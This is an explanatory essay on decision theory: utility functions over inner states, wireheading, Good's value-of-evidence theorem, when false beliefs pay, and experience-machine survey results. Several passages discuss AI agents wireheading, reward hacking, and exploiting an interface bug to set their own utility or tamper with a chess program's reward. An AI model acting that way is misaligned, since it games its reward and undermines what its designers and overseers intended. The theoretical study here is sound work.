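# Utility functions over an agent's own inner states, and when manipulating one's own beliefs is rational

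## What a utility function can be about

Decision theory studies how choices should follow from beliefs and preferences. It represents preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but possibly an animal or a machine. Textbook examples mostly concern outcomes in the outside world, such as money won or lives saved, but agents can also want things about themselves, such as to feel calm, to feel admired, or to have a lot of some chemical in the brain. An agent that wants its own mind to be in a certain state may do better by its own standard if it changes its beliefs rather than the outside world.

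Three examples show the range of things a utility function can be about. A gardener wants her garden to flourish, a man wants to feel important, and an agent of some unspecified kind wants a high level of dopamine, one of the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. A convincing false belief that all is going well would not help the gardener's roses, but it might give the man everything he wants. Whether it would raise anybody's dopamine depends on chemistry. To say when such a belief is worth having, we need a way to score choices and a way to sort goals.

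### Beliefs, preferences and expected utility

Schwarz's lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduce expected utility with an example. Someone finds a mushroom that could be a tasty paddy straw or a deadly death cap. Her credence in a claim is the probability she gives it, from 0 to 1. Suppose her credence is 0.8 for paddy straw and 0.2 for death cap. A good meal has utility +1 for her, staying hungry −1, and death −100. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by her credence in the state that would produce it. Eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, and leaving it has an expected utility of −1. On the standard view, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, so she should go hungry even though the mushroom is probably a paddy straw.

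Schwarz uses "rational" to mean only that an act makes sense given the agent's beliefs and goals, whatever those goals are. The goals need not be selfish or admirable.

Choices between gambles can determine an agent's utilities. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), describe a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale: 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok, 1 for Cardiff. The numbers 1, 4 and 5 would do equally well, because only the relative sizes of the gaps matter. Changing those relative sizes can change which option is best, even if the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Briggs, in the same encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*,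 considers a walker who sees a 60 percent chance of rain. With utilities of 5 for carrying an umbrella, 0 for getting wet and 10 for walking dry and unburdened, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it at home has 4.4.

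Credences should respond to evidence. In Schwarz's example, a person has credence 1/2 that a liquid is acidic, but credence 9/10 on the supposition that litmus paper turns red in it. She dips the paper and it turns red, so her credence in acid should now be 9/10. Lin's *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the rule for this update, called conditionalisation, in two steps: set the credence in every possibility the evidence rules out to zero, then scale up the rest in proportion until they sum to 1. Suppose she began with 0.45 on "acid, and the paper turns red", 0.05 on "no acid, and the paper turns red", and the remaining 0.5 on the paper not turning red. Seeing the paper turn red reduces that 0.5 to 0, and scaling up turns the 0.45 and 0.05 into 0.9 and 0.1.

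This rule also gives a standard for recognising belief manipulation, which is anything an agent does to make its later beliefs differ from what its evidence supports. For example, she would be manipulating her beliefs if she saw the paper stay blue and then took a drug that left her 90 percent sure of acid.

### Why utility is not pleasure

The classical utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists, as Briggs explains, typically use it to describe preference, so saying that one outcome has more utility for an agent than another just means that the agent prefers it.

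If utility were pleasure, maximising expected utility would mean maximising expected pleasure, and every rational agent would have the same inward goal. There could be no gardener of the kind described above, only people who garden for their own pleasure. Schwarz points out that we can easily imagine agents with other goals, such as a mother who knowingly accepts hardship for her children or a soldier who chooses a painful death to save comrades. The claim that real people are never like this is a claim about human psychology, so it needs evidence, and a definition of "utility" cannot settle it.

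Peter de Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* rejects a subtler argument for the inward view. The argument is that the outside world can affect a choice only through the chooser's mind, so the chooser can only compare anticipated experiences. This would mean that anyone willing to die for others must expect a moment of enormous satisfaction just before the end. De Blanc's reply, which seems right, is that a deliberating agent predicts whole futures, each containing a predicted world as well as a predicted self. Although the prediction is in the agent's mind now, the utility function doesn't have to depend on the predicted mind. It can just as well depend on how many people are alive in the predicted world, or how many of them have ice cream.

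Schwarz distinguishes basic desires from derived ones. A person who wants a hammer in order to hang a picture has only a derived desire for the hammer. If the gardener cared for her roses only because they cheer her up, her basic desire would be for cheerfulness, and she would belong in the same category as the man who wants to feel important. She belongs in a different category because she wants the garden to flourish for its own sake.

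Derived desires change with an agent's beliefs, while basic ones can stay the same. Schwarz imagines someone who wants to be free from pain and to be admired. Having both is worth 5 to her, having neither −5, freedom from pain without admiration 0, and admiration with pain 1. How much she wants to be in pain depends on how likely she thinks it is that pain would bring admiration. At a credence of 0.5, the utility of pain is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. At 0.9 it rises to 0.4, although the four basic values have not changed. To determine what a utility function is about, we therefore have to look at those basic values rather than at what the agent is currently pursuing.

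### Four kinds of goal

In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Xu and Hubinger classify what a utility function can be about by drawing a line between an agent and its environment. They call the line "Cartesian" after Descartes, who took mind and body to be separate substances. Environmental states (here, the garden) lie outside the line, and internal states (the gardener's beliefs, memories and moods) lie inside it. Observations cross the line inwards, and actions cross it outwards.

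Four maps join the environment's states, the agent's observations, its internal states and its actions into a loop. *Observe* leads from the state of the environment to what reaches the agent's senses. For example, a gardener sees wilting leaves. *Orient* leads from the observation and her previous internal state to a new internal state, in which she believes that the roses are dry. *Decide* leads from that internal state to an action, fetching the watering can. *Execute* leads from the action and the present state of the garden to its next state, and the loop starts again. The maps can be probabilistic, so the water may reach the roots or miss them.

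The mathematical starting point is the partially observable Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. Xu and Hubinger take out the reward and put in a set of internal states. In the usual model, reward depends on the environment's state and the agent's action, which leaves nowhere to put a goal about a feeling. In theirs, every moment *t* yields a record of four items, *c*ₜ = (*e*, *i*, *a*, *o*), for environmental state, internal state, action and observation. A utility function assigns a number to some or all of the items, and the agent maximises the expected value of the sum

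*U*(*c*₀) + *U*(*c*₁) + *U*(*c*₂) + …

The function may also vary with time, so an agent can care only about the present moment or about the whole future. Xu and Hubinger translate the usual model into their own by treating the internal state as the agent's set of credences about the environment and *orient* as the updating rule.

There are four pure kinds of goal, in which utility depends on a single item of the record. A paperclip maximiser has an external-state goal, since its utility is the number of paperclips in *e*, the state of the universe. In Xu and Hubinger's version, it sees the universe only through a computer monitor and acts on it only with a keyboard and mouse, but it values what is on the screen only as evidence about paperclips. Happiness bot cares only about being happy, so it has an internal-state goal, and its utility depends on *i*. Virtual-reality bot wants to build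 itself a perfect simulated environment. It has an observation goal, since its utility depends on *o*, the stream of observations, whatever causes them. Twitch bot's utility depends on *a*, its action. It has no sensors, one internal state and two possible actions, twitching and not twitching. Twitching now has utility 1, and everything else has utility 0.

Xu and Hubinger think that very few natural agents care only about internal states or only about actions, and most people presumably care about a mixture of things. Someone who values both the state of the world and her own happiness has a utility function over *e* and *i* together. So does Schwarz's person who wants to be pain-free and admired, because the pain is in her and the admiration is in other people (wanting to *feel* admired would concern her own inner state). A person who wants the best results for everyone but refuses to lie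 to get them cares about *e* and *a*. It is often impossible to tell from behaviour alone which mixture an agent has, but Xu and Hubinger's definitions depend on the agent's internal workings, specifically on what its calculations are about.

The difference between observations (*o*) and internal states (*i*) is the easiest to overlook. In a thermostat there is almost no difference, because each sensor reading corresponds to one internal state, and Xu and Hubinger find it equally simple to describe the device as caring about either. In people, the same observation often leads to different internal states, as when a compliment pleases someone one day and irritates them the next.

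### Two kinds of wireheading

Wireheading means obtaining a reward signal or a feeling directly, without the events that normally cause it. The name comes from the image of a wire running into the brain. Xu and Hubinger observe that the term covers two quite different agents. Happiness bot wireheads by changing its internal state, for instance with an actual wire. It might also build itself a pleasant simulation as a means to the same end, because observations affect internal states. Virtual-reality bot wireheads by changing its observations. It typically has no reason to alter its own brain, since feeling bliss while facing a blank wall would not achieve its goal.

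Neither agent is making a mistake, since each does well by its own utility function. Xu and Hubinger imagine agents of the other kind being baffled by agents like the gardener and wondering whether they have never heard of virtual reality. They conclude that wireheading is a confused concept. Their test case is twitch bot, an agent that only wants to twitch, and neither yes nor no seems right as an answer to whether it is wireheading.

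Other writers use "wireheading" differently. *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* applies it to an agent that would rather falsely believe it has reached its goals than reach them, so the term concerns belief rather than pleasure or sensation. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reserves it for interference with how a reward is computed or observed, and treats it as one form of reward hacking, the exploitation of loopholes in a reward. On that definition, an agent that wireheads fails to do what somebody intended the reward to encourage. No such intention applies to happiness bot if it is considered simply as an agent with a goal. Calling something wireheading therefore doesn't settle whether the agent is acting against its own goal. It is more useful to ask which item of the record the agent is trying to change. By that test, the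 delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them, belongs with virtual-reality bot.

### Where the agent ends

These distinctions depend on a boundary between agent and environment that does not exist in nature. A brain is part of the world, and Xu and Hubinger themselves list the artificial boundary as a major problem with their approach. Even the wire case raises this problem. In their loop, an internal state changes only through *orient*, which works on observations. With an electrode, an action rearranges part of the environment, which then alters the internal state directly, bypassing the senses. The loop has no arrow for this. One could count the electric current as an observation, but then the distinction between happiness bot and virtual-reality bot begins to blur. Alternatively, one could admit that the agent's insides are also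 part of the environment.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles to good reasoning for an agent that is a physical system inside the world it is trying to steer, and whose parts can be modified and can work at cross purposes. Formal theory has been slow to account for such agents. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI, an idealised learning agent that theorists use as a gold standard, as a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. That assumption would be false for an agent that could undergo brain surgery. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) presents a model without the dualism, in which the environment's own dynamics simulate the agent within a finite region, so the environment always has more capacity than any agent it contains.

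The line between internal and external remains usable for most purposes. Xu and Hubinger remark that people found out they consist of atoms and carried on acting. But "internal" covers rather different kinds of states. Dopamine is the awkward case, because its level is a physical quantity that a laboratory could measure, and an agent that wants it high can be wrong about it, much as the gardener can be wrong about the state of her roots. It is much harder to see how the man who wants to feel important could feel important and be mistaken about that.

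## Why an agent with goals about the world does not want to be fooled

The gardener can be wrong about her roses, so she could aim to improve the garden or to raise her later opinion of it. Perceived utility measures how successful she will later believe she has been.

### Two ways to score a choice

Suppose she has to choose between taking a pill and working on the garden for a season. With the pill, the garden will be dead, which is worth 0 to her, but she will be certain that it is perfect, and a perfect garden would be worth 10. If she works, the garden will be worth 6 on average, and she will see its true condition.

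*Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* shows how a designer could accidentally build an agent that takes the pill. The designer writes a routine that estimates the utility of the world from the agent's current knowledge, and has the agent choose the action it expects will make the routine return the highest number. The agent predicts that the routine will return 10 after the pill and an average of 6 after the work, so it takes the pill. The remedy is to run the routine at the time of choice, on the outcomes the agent predicts for each action. The agent predicts that the garden will be dead after the pill, so the pill scores 0 and the agent chooses the work.

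In symbols, if P is the agent's present credence, an act has these two scores:

expected utility = Σ P(*w* | act) × *U*(*w*), summed over possible worlds *w*

expected perceived utility = Σ P(*b* | act) × *V*(*b*), summed over possible later states of belief *b*

Here *V*(*b*) is the utility that someone with beliefs *b* would expect the world to have. A gardener who maximises expected perceived utility can know that the pill kills roses, but she gives that knowledge no weight because she will not have it later.

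Suppose instead that the pill works with probability *p*, and that otherwise she wakes up knowing the garden is dead. Taking it has an expected perceived utility of 10*p*, so an agent that cares about perceived utility takes it once *p* exceeds 0.6. The expected utility of taking it is 0 whatever *p* is, so an agent that cares about the garden won't take it, however reliable it is.

### Present goals and later goals

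Another sort of pill could change what the gardener wants instead of what she believes, so that a dead garden delighted her. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that at every step chooses an ordinary action and the utility function it will have at the next step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, discounted by a factor of γ for each step into the future.

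Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Such an agent does best by adopting a function that returns 1 for everything. With discount factor γ, its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. No plan can give a higher total because utility is at most 1 at every step. A realistic agent scores the whole future by its present function and foresees how a modified self would act. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will make only modifications that keep its later choices optimal by its original function.

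Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its own utility permanently to 1. A hedonistic agent uses the bug. A realistic agent leaves it alone, because it foresees that a successor with nothing to gain from winning would play worse chess. Foresight matters as well as the choice of utility function. An agent that scores outcomes by its present function but overlooks the effect on its own later behaviour is indifferent to the change, and may make it by accident. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the same kind of explanation for why he does not become a methamphetamine addict. His present model of the world predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his wife.

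Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program so that it gives reward for lost games. This is possible because the agent's original utility is the reward it receives, which makes its goal an observation goal. Scoring by present goals protects whatever goal the agent has, but it keeps the agent interested in the real garden or the real game only if the original goal was about that.

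Some agents do seem to need to evaluate their acts by the goals they will have later. *Value Learners and Wireheading* describes a drone that must deliver a sandwich to someone whose location it does not know but could learn at a small loss of utility. Its current utility function ranks no destination above any other, so learning the location appears to bring no benefit unless the drone evaluates that act by the utility function it will have afterwards. But we can also describe the case without a change of goal. If the drone's goal has always been to get the sandwich to that person, it lacks a fact about where the person is, and its current utility function already gives it a reason to find out.

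### Free evidence never lowers expected utility

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a standard agent never has reason to turn down free evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the proof to a puzzle of the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse has one probability of winning given that a champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything known about the race. Ayer asked why, if each probability is correct relative to its evidence, we should bet on the one that uses more. Good answered that acting on more evidence has at least as high an expected utility as acting on less. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note unpublished at his death in 1930, had already proved much the same thing, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

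The gardener's case illustrates the proof. Her roses are wilting, and her credence is 0.6 that the soil is too dry and 0.4 that it is waterlogged. Watering is worth 10 if the soil is dry and 0 if it is waterlogged. Draining is worth 2 if the soil is dry and 8 if it is waterlogged. If she acts at once, watering has an expected utility of 6 and draining has 4.4, so she waters.

She could first push a finger into the soil. This does not in itself lower her utility, but it is not a perfectly reliable test. Suppose her credences are 0.5 that the soil is too dry and feels dry, 0.1 that it is too dry but feels damp, 0.1 that it is waterlogged but feels dry at the surface, and 0.3 that it is waterlogged and feels damp. The table splits the expected utility of each act according to what she would feel. For example, the entry for watering when the soil feels dry is 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.

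| | Soil feels dry | Soil feels damp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Drain | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Best act in each column | 5 | 2.6 | 7.6 |

To act at once is to pick a row and receive its total. To look first is to pick the best entry in each column. The best entry in a column is never smaller than the entry in the row she would otherwise have chosen, so the sum of the best entries cannot be smaller than that row's total. That is the whole proof. For acts *a*, states *s* and possible observations *e*, it reads

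Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(*s*, *e*) *U*(*a*, *s*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(*s*, *e*) *U*(*a*, *s*)

The two sides are equal only when the same act is best whatever she observes. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the left-hand side to a government that picks the best tax regime for each US state, and the right-hand side to one that must impose the same regime on all of them.

The table also shows how useful a manipulated belief would be to her in deciding what to do. A pill that made her certain the soil was dry, whatever its condition, would make her water it every time, for an expected utility of 6. A pill that made her certain it was waterlogged would leave her with 4.4. A belief that does not vary with the soil can only select a row, and she could have selected the better row without it. The theorem concerns what she should expect before she looks, so looking can still turn out badly. There is a 0.1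 chance that the soil is too dry but feels damp, in which case she drains it and gets 2 instead of 10. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) restates the theorem as the principle that such an agent trusts a better-informed version of itself.

"Free" means requiring no money or time and giving up no other opportunities. Even with this restriction, Ahmed and Salow think the theorem is less obvious than it looks. They imagine a clock with 60 unmarked positions and an observer who can read the hand only to within one position on either side. If the hand is at 53, the observer can learn from a glance only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so the observer gives a credence of about 0.67 to "even", which is false. Likewise, whenever the hand is at an even position, the observer favours "odd". Someone who can buy a bet on odd or on even, at 60 cents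 for a payout of a dollar, would do better not to look, since looking leads to the losing bet every time. The example depends on the disputed idea that we can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly which evidence we have received. If it works, it gives an agent with an external-state goal a reason to avoid a misleading glance, but not a reason to want to be misled.

### Expected later credence equals present credence

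If the gardener tests the soil, she knows that her credence in dryness will change, but she cannot expect it to change in a particular direction on average. With probability 0.6 the soil will feel dry and her credence will rise from 0.6 to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. With probability 0.4 it will feel damp and her credence will fall to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The average is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.6, which is where she started. For any claim *H* and possible evidence *E*,

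P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) P(not *E*)

The left-hand side is her present credence and the right-hand side is her expected later credence. They are equal because, if *H* is true, it is true either with *E* or without it.

If new evidence will probably raise an agent's credence slightly, a smaller chance of a larger fall has to balance the rise. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) works through a case that can be put in terms of a coin. An analyst begins with equal credence in two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that its chance of heads is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Five heads in a row raise the credence in the second hypothesis to about 0.84. Another head, which has probability 0.80, would raise it to 0.90, and a tail, which has probability 0.20, would lower it to 0.60. The average of these two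 credences, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.84.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* concludes that no plan for gathering evidence can legitimately make someone more confident of a fixed claim on average. He illustrates this with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, in which the accusers took both fear and calm as proof of a prisoner's guilt. A fixed claim is one whose truth the plan does not affect. Watering dry roses makes them more likely to live, so the gardener can properly expect to become more confident that they will, but only by as much as watering improves their chances.

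Predictable changes of that sort are therefore a warning sign. *Polarization Is Not Standard Bayesian* applies the rule to politics. People can often foresee how their opinions will drift, given where they live and whom they know, but a standard Bayesian agent could not. The gardener's pill is a much cruder case. She is already certain that if she takes it, the garden will be dead and she will believe it is perfect.

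The same averaging applies to utilities, which is why the two scoring rules are easy to confuse. If the gardener keeps updating on her evidence, then her average later estimate of the garden's utility, given any act, equals her present estimate given that act. Expected utility and expected perceived utility then rank all her options identically. The rankings can differ only when she can manipulate her beliefs, that is, when some available act would make her later beliefs depart from her evidence. A designer who tested an agent only in situations without such acts would see no difference between the two rules.

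### The step that fails when beliefs matter in themselves

Good's proof uses the same utilities whether or not the agent has looked. Watering dry soil is worth 10 to the gardener whether she acts at once or feels the soil first. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, writes the assumption as *U*(*A* ∧ *S* ∧ *E*) = *U*(*A* ∧ *S*). For a given act and state, learning *E* does not change how good the outcome is.

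His example of its failure is a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who may first find out who the villain is. Suppose the novel is worth 8 with its suspense intact and 2 without it, and the biography is worth 5. Choosing at once gives 8. Looking first gives 5, because learning any name spoils the novel and makes the biography the better choice. Looking changes the entries in the table, so the best entry in each column may be smaller than the one the reader would have had without looking. The harm comes from the reader's belief that they know who the villain is, whoever it is.

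A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested treating "reading the novel and discovering the villain" as a different act from "reading the novel". That would preserve the equation, but looking first would then remove an option. Good's proof assumes the same options before and after looking, so the guarantee fails either way. To cover cases like this, we have to write utility as *U*(*a*, *s*, *b*), where *b* is the agent's beliefs. The gardener's utility doesn't depend on *b*, but the utility of the man who wants to feel important does, so he may have reason to avoid information that would make him feel less important.

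### When a false belief helps an agent with a goal about the world

An agent with goals about the world can still have reason to want a false belief. Good's proof also assumes that the agent's acts, including the act of looking, don't change the probabilities of the states. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls this condition act-state independence and notes that extra information can lower expected utility in games, where the condition fails. In a simple example from Schwarz, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes someone would choose without evidence, and has put a dollar in that box. Someone who chooses blindly gets the dollar, but someone who reads and follows a note that names the right box with 90 percent reliability can expect only 90 cents.

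False beliefs can similarly help someone reach a goal when other people can read her mind. Suppose the gardener is selling her house to pay for the garden. She owes the bank $200,000, and if she has not sold by a certain date, the bank will take the house and she will get nothing. Buyers can tell from her face how much she thinks she owes, and they offer $1,000 more than that. With an accurate belief, she clears $1,000. If she believed she owed $230,000, they would offer $231,000 and she would clear $31,000, but one time in five no buyer could go that high and she would lose the sale. On average, the false belief would raise 0.8 × $31,000 = $24,800 for the garden. A poker face would raise the same amount, if she had one and asked the same price. If every buyer and seller adopted such false beliefs, their bargaining advantages would tend to cancel out, but the beliefs would still cause other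 mistakes.

The seller can also use a false belief about her debt to commit herself to a minimum price, even when nobody can read her. She may know that on the last day she will lose her nerve and accept anything above what she thinks she owes. If she believed she owed $230,000, she would hold out for more than that. The method is unreliable, because she will correct for the inflation if she remembers that she inflates such figures. A contract with a heavy penalty for selling below $231,000 would hold her to the price and leave her beliefs accurate.

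Confidence can improve performance. Suppose a gardener has an old rose that is worth 4 where it stands, 10 if she moves it successfully, and 0 if she kills it. When she judges her chances accurately, she is nervous, her hands shake, and she has a 0.3 chance of success. Moving the rose is then worth 3, so she should leave it alone. If being certain of success would steady her hands enough to raise the chance to 0.5, moving it would be worth 5, and by her current beliefs and goals she should make herself certain, even though the certainty is unjustified. But certainty also affects her decision. If it raised the chance only to 0.35, she would still move the rose, because she would be certain of success, and she would be trading a rose worth 4 for a gamble worth 3.5. A drug that steadied her hands without changing her beliefs would avoid that problem.

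The simplest case where an agent should want a false belief is one where someone rewards her for holding it. Suppose a patron who can read minds offers to install irrigation, raising the garden's value from 6 to 9, if the gardener believes that a box contains a red ball, when in fact the ball is blue. None of the gardener's decisions depend on the ball's colour, so she should take a pill that produces the belief if she can get one.

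In all these cases the belief changes P(*w* | act), the probability of a good outcome in the world, without changing *U*(*w*). If the patron withdrew his offer, the gardener would have no reason to want the belief about the ball. She would even accept a false belief that made her miserable if it led to a better garden. Suppose the patron offers to tend the garden himself, to a value of 9, if she spends the rest of her life believing that it died. Her own honest work would be worth only 6, so by her present utility function she should accept. An agent that maximised expected perceived utility would score the offer at 0 and refuse.

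## Telling a goal about feelings from a goal about the world

A gardener who would accept lifelong grief in return for a better garden seems to want something other than a feeling. Psychological hedonists deny that such people exist, because they hold that everyone's only basic desire is for their own pleasure and freedom from pain. On this view, every human being has an internal-state goal.

### The argument that all goals are about pleasure

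One argument for psychological hedonism starts from what happens in someone's mind just before a choice:

1. Before she chooses, she imagines the results of her options.
2. The thought of one result is more pleasant, or less painful, than the thoughts of the others, and she picks that option.
3. The pleasantness of the thought causes her choice.
4. Whatever causes a choice in this way is what the chooser is aiming at.
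5. So she is always aiming at pleasure.

The first three steps may be roughly true, at least when people don't act from habit. The fourth is mistaken because it confuses the cause of a choice with its goal. The gardener's pleasure at the thought of roses in bloom may get her out of bed to water them, but the thought is about roses. She already has this pleasure before she does anything, so if it were all she wanted, she could stay in bed and go on imagining.

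A hedonist could answer that she wants the later pleasure of seeing the roses. On the discussion site LessWrong, one participant tested this answer with a choice between two futures for a sister who lives on Mars. In one, the sister is well, but she and the chooser never hear from each other again. In the other, the sister dies and a chatbot without feelings impersonates her in happy weekly chats. In both cases the chooser forgets having chosen. This participant would pick the first future without hesitation, although the second contains more pleasure for the chooser. Another participant replied that the pain of thinking about picking the chatbot, felt at the moment of choice, would outweigh the milder pain of missing the sister later.

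The hedonist can give that reply to any example. Suppose the chooser could first take a pill that removed the pain of picking the chatbot. Someone who only wanted to avoid pain would take the pill and then pick the chatbot. If the chooser refuses the pill, the hedonist can say that the thought of taking it hurts too. But these pains then occur exactly where someone who wanted the sister to live would refuse, and the obvious explanation is that the chooser wants her to live.

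Yudkowsky (2007), in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, recalls telling the futurist Greg Stock that he would never take a pill that simulated the joy of scientific discovery, even if it was much more fun than doing science. He accepts that people tend to do things that make them happy, but denies that a consequence of an act must be the only reason for it. If he takes an ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, he can value the pain relief both for its own sake and as a means to finishing the post. To reduce all value to happiness, we would have to show that happiness is the only consequence that counts in any decision, not just that it is always the most important one.

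Yudkowsky's utility function depends on both the state of the world and inner states. He would not care about beautiful pictures on a screen in a closed room if nobody ever saw them. A scientific discovery has its full value for him only if it is genuine and somebody takes joy in it.

One commenter on the essay suggested that "happiness" is our word for whatever a person ultimately wants. This would make hedonism true by definition but uninformative, so we could no longer infer from it that anyone would take Stock's pill.

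### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick devised a choice that separates having pleasant experiences from the experienced events actually happening. In the 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes in full, you can choose to plug into a machine that gives you any experiences you like for the rest of your life. You could have the experience of writing a great poem or of loving someone who loves you back. Once inside, you would not remember having plugged in. Everyone else can have a machine too, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

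Philosophers have mostly used the machine against prudential hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person who lives it. A prudential hedonist can admit that people refuse the machine and say they are wrong about what is good for them. A psychological hedonist can't say this, because on that view nobody could knowingly prefer the less pleasant life. Matthew Silverstein has tried to explain the refusals as a search for pleasure after all. This is partly plausible, since people put off going to the dentist to stay comfortable for the moment, and they may refuse the machine for a similar reason, even though Nozick tells them to ignore any distress they would feel at plugging in.

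Tomasik (2014) offers a simpler explanation, that a person's own happiness is only one term in her utility function. In his example, her own happiness has a weight of 1, the happiness of her two children and her brother 0.5 each, her spouse's 0.3 and her best friend's 0.1. Suppose a machine would make her believe that the others were all perfectly happy. If it raised her own happiness by 5 and her absence lowered each of theirs by 3, she would gain 5 and lose 3 × 1.9 = 5.7, so she should refuse. If it raised her own happiness by 6 instead, she should accept. Someone who accepts the machine may therefore still care about the world outside it.

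*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) reports a survey in which 66 of 79 first-year students (84 percent) chose reality over the machine in Nozick's 1974 scenario. About a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that broke the rules of the thought experiment, such as a worry that it might not work. Others said they had responsibilities to other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such moral answers as a distortion, because the machine is supposed to test theories of well-being, but they are useful evidence of what people's goals are about. For example, one philosopher told another researcher, Guido Löhr, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," which describes an external-state goal.

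### Leaving a machine you are already in

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to the door, apologises for the mistake and asks whether they want to be unplugged. One group of 24 heard nothing about their real lives, another heard that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and the rest heard that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

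In these cases the machine is the familiar option, so a preference for the familiar favours the machine. Weijers wanted a choice in which neither option was more familiar. He described a stranger, Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Boris has to settle permanently in one or the other, and he will forget having chosen. Weijers asked which choice would be best for Boris himself, ignoring effects on anyone else.

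In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objected that the machine in Weijers's scenario was far more pleasant than reality. In Rowland's version, Boris has had half of his best experiences in the machine and half in reality, and he will be equally happy whichever he chooses.

| Choice | Researcher | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave real life for the machine | Weijers | 79 | 16% |
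| Stay in the machine, or go to a real prison | De Brigard | 24 | 87% |
| Stay in the machine, or go to an unknown real life | De Brigard | 24 | 46% |
| Stay in the machine, or be a real millionaire | De Brigard | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, if the machine is much more pleasant | Weijers | 82 | 55% |
| Boris, if both lives are equally pleasant | Rowland | 81 | 10% |

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that it best explains why people refuse Nozick's experience machine. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends a similar view and adds risk aversion as another possible influence. Nozick's argument depends on the refusals showing that reality matters to people in itself. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, reject that inference because people's answers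 change so much when the status quo changes.

They are right that the 84 percent figure doesn't measure how much people care about reality, since some of those people would refuse to leave any life they were used to. But the bias doesn't show that people care only about feelings. If De Brigard's students had wanted only to stay where they were, the description of the outside world should have mattered little, yet far more of them stayed when the alternative was prison. Rowland suggests that many people value both pleasure and contact with reality, but give pleasure more weight. Such people would avoid the real prison and might well leave for Monaco.

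Weijers's figures also suggest that the status quo explains only part of the change. In an earlier run of his survey, 48 percent (45 of 93) recommended the machine to Boris when he had simply been offered a permanent place in one, and 60 percent (75 of 124) did when he had already spent half his life in one. That 12-point difference is much smaller than the gap of nearly 40 points between Nozick's scenario and the final Boris scenario. Status quo bias may still explain some of the remaining gap, because people may be less attached to the status quo when they choose for a stranger.

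Choosing to stay in an experience machine isn't always irrational, either. *Experience machine experiments* (Weijers 2018) discusses Basil Smith's proposal that people want to keep their existing relationships. A student who refuses to leave De Brigard's machine may be thinking of the friends she would lose. If so, her goal may be about them rather than her own feelings, even though she has learned that her life with them was simulated.

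Rowland's result is the best evidence in the table that people care about more than feelings, because the two lives differ only in their contact with reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good. But he asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. A stronger objection is what the encyclopedia calls the freebie problem. When both lives are equally pleasant, choosing reality sacrifices no pleasure, so even someone who is 99 percent sure that only pleasure matters should choose it in case she is wrong. Rowland's respondents may therefore give reality very little weight. They were also judging what was good for Boris, which may differ from what they would want for themselves.

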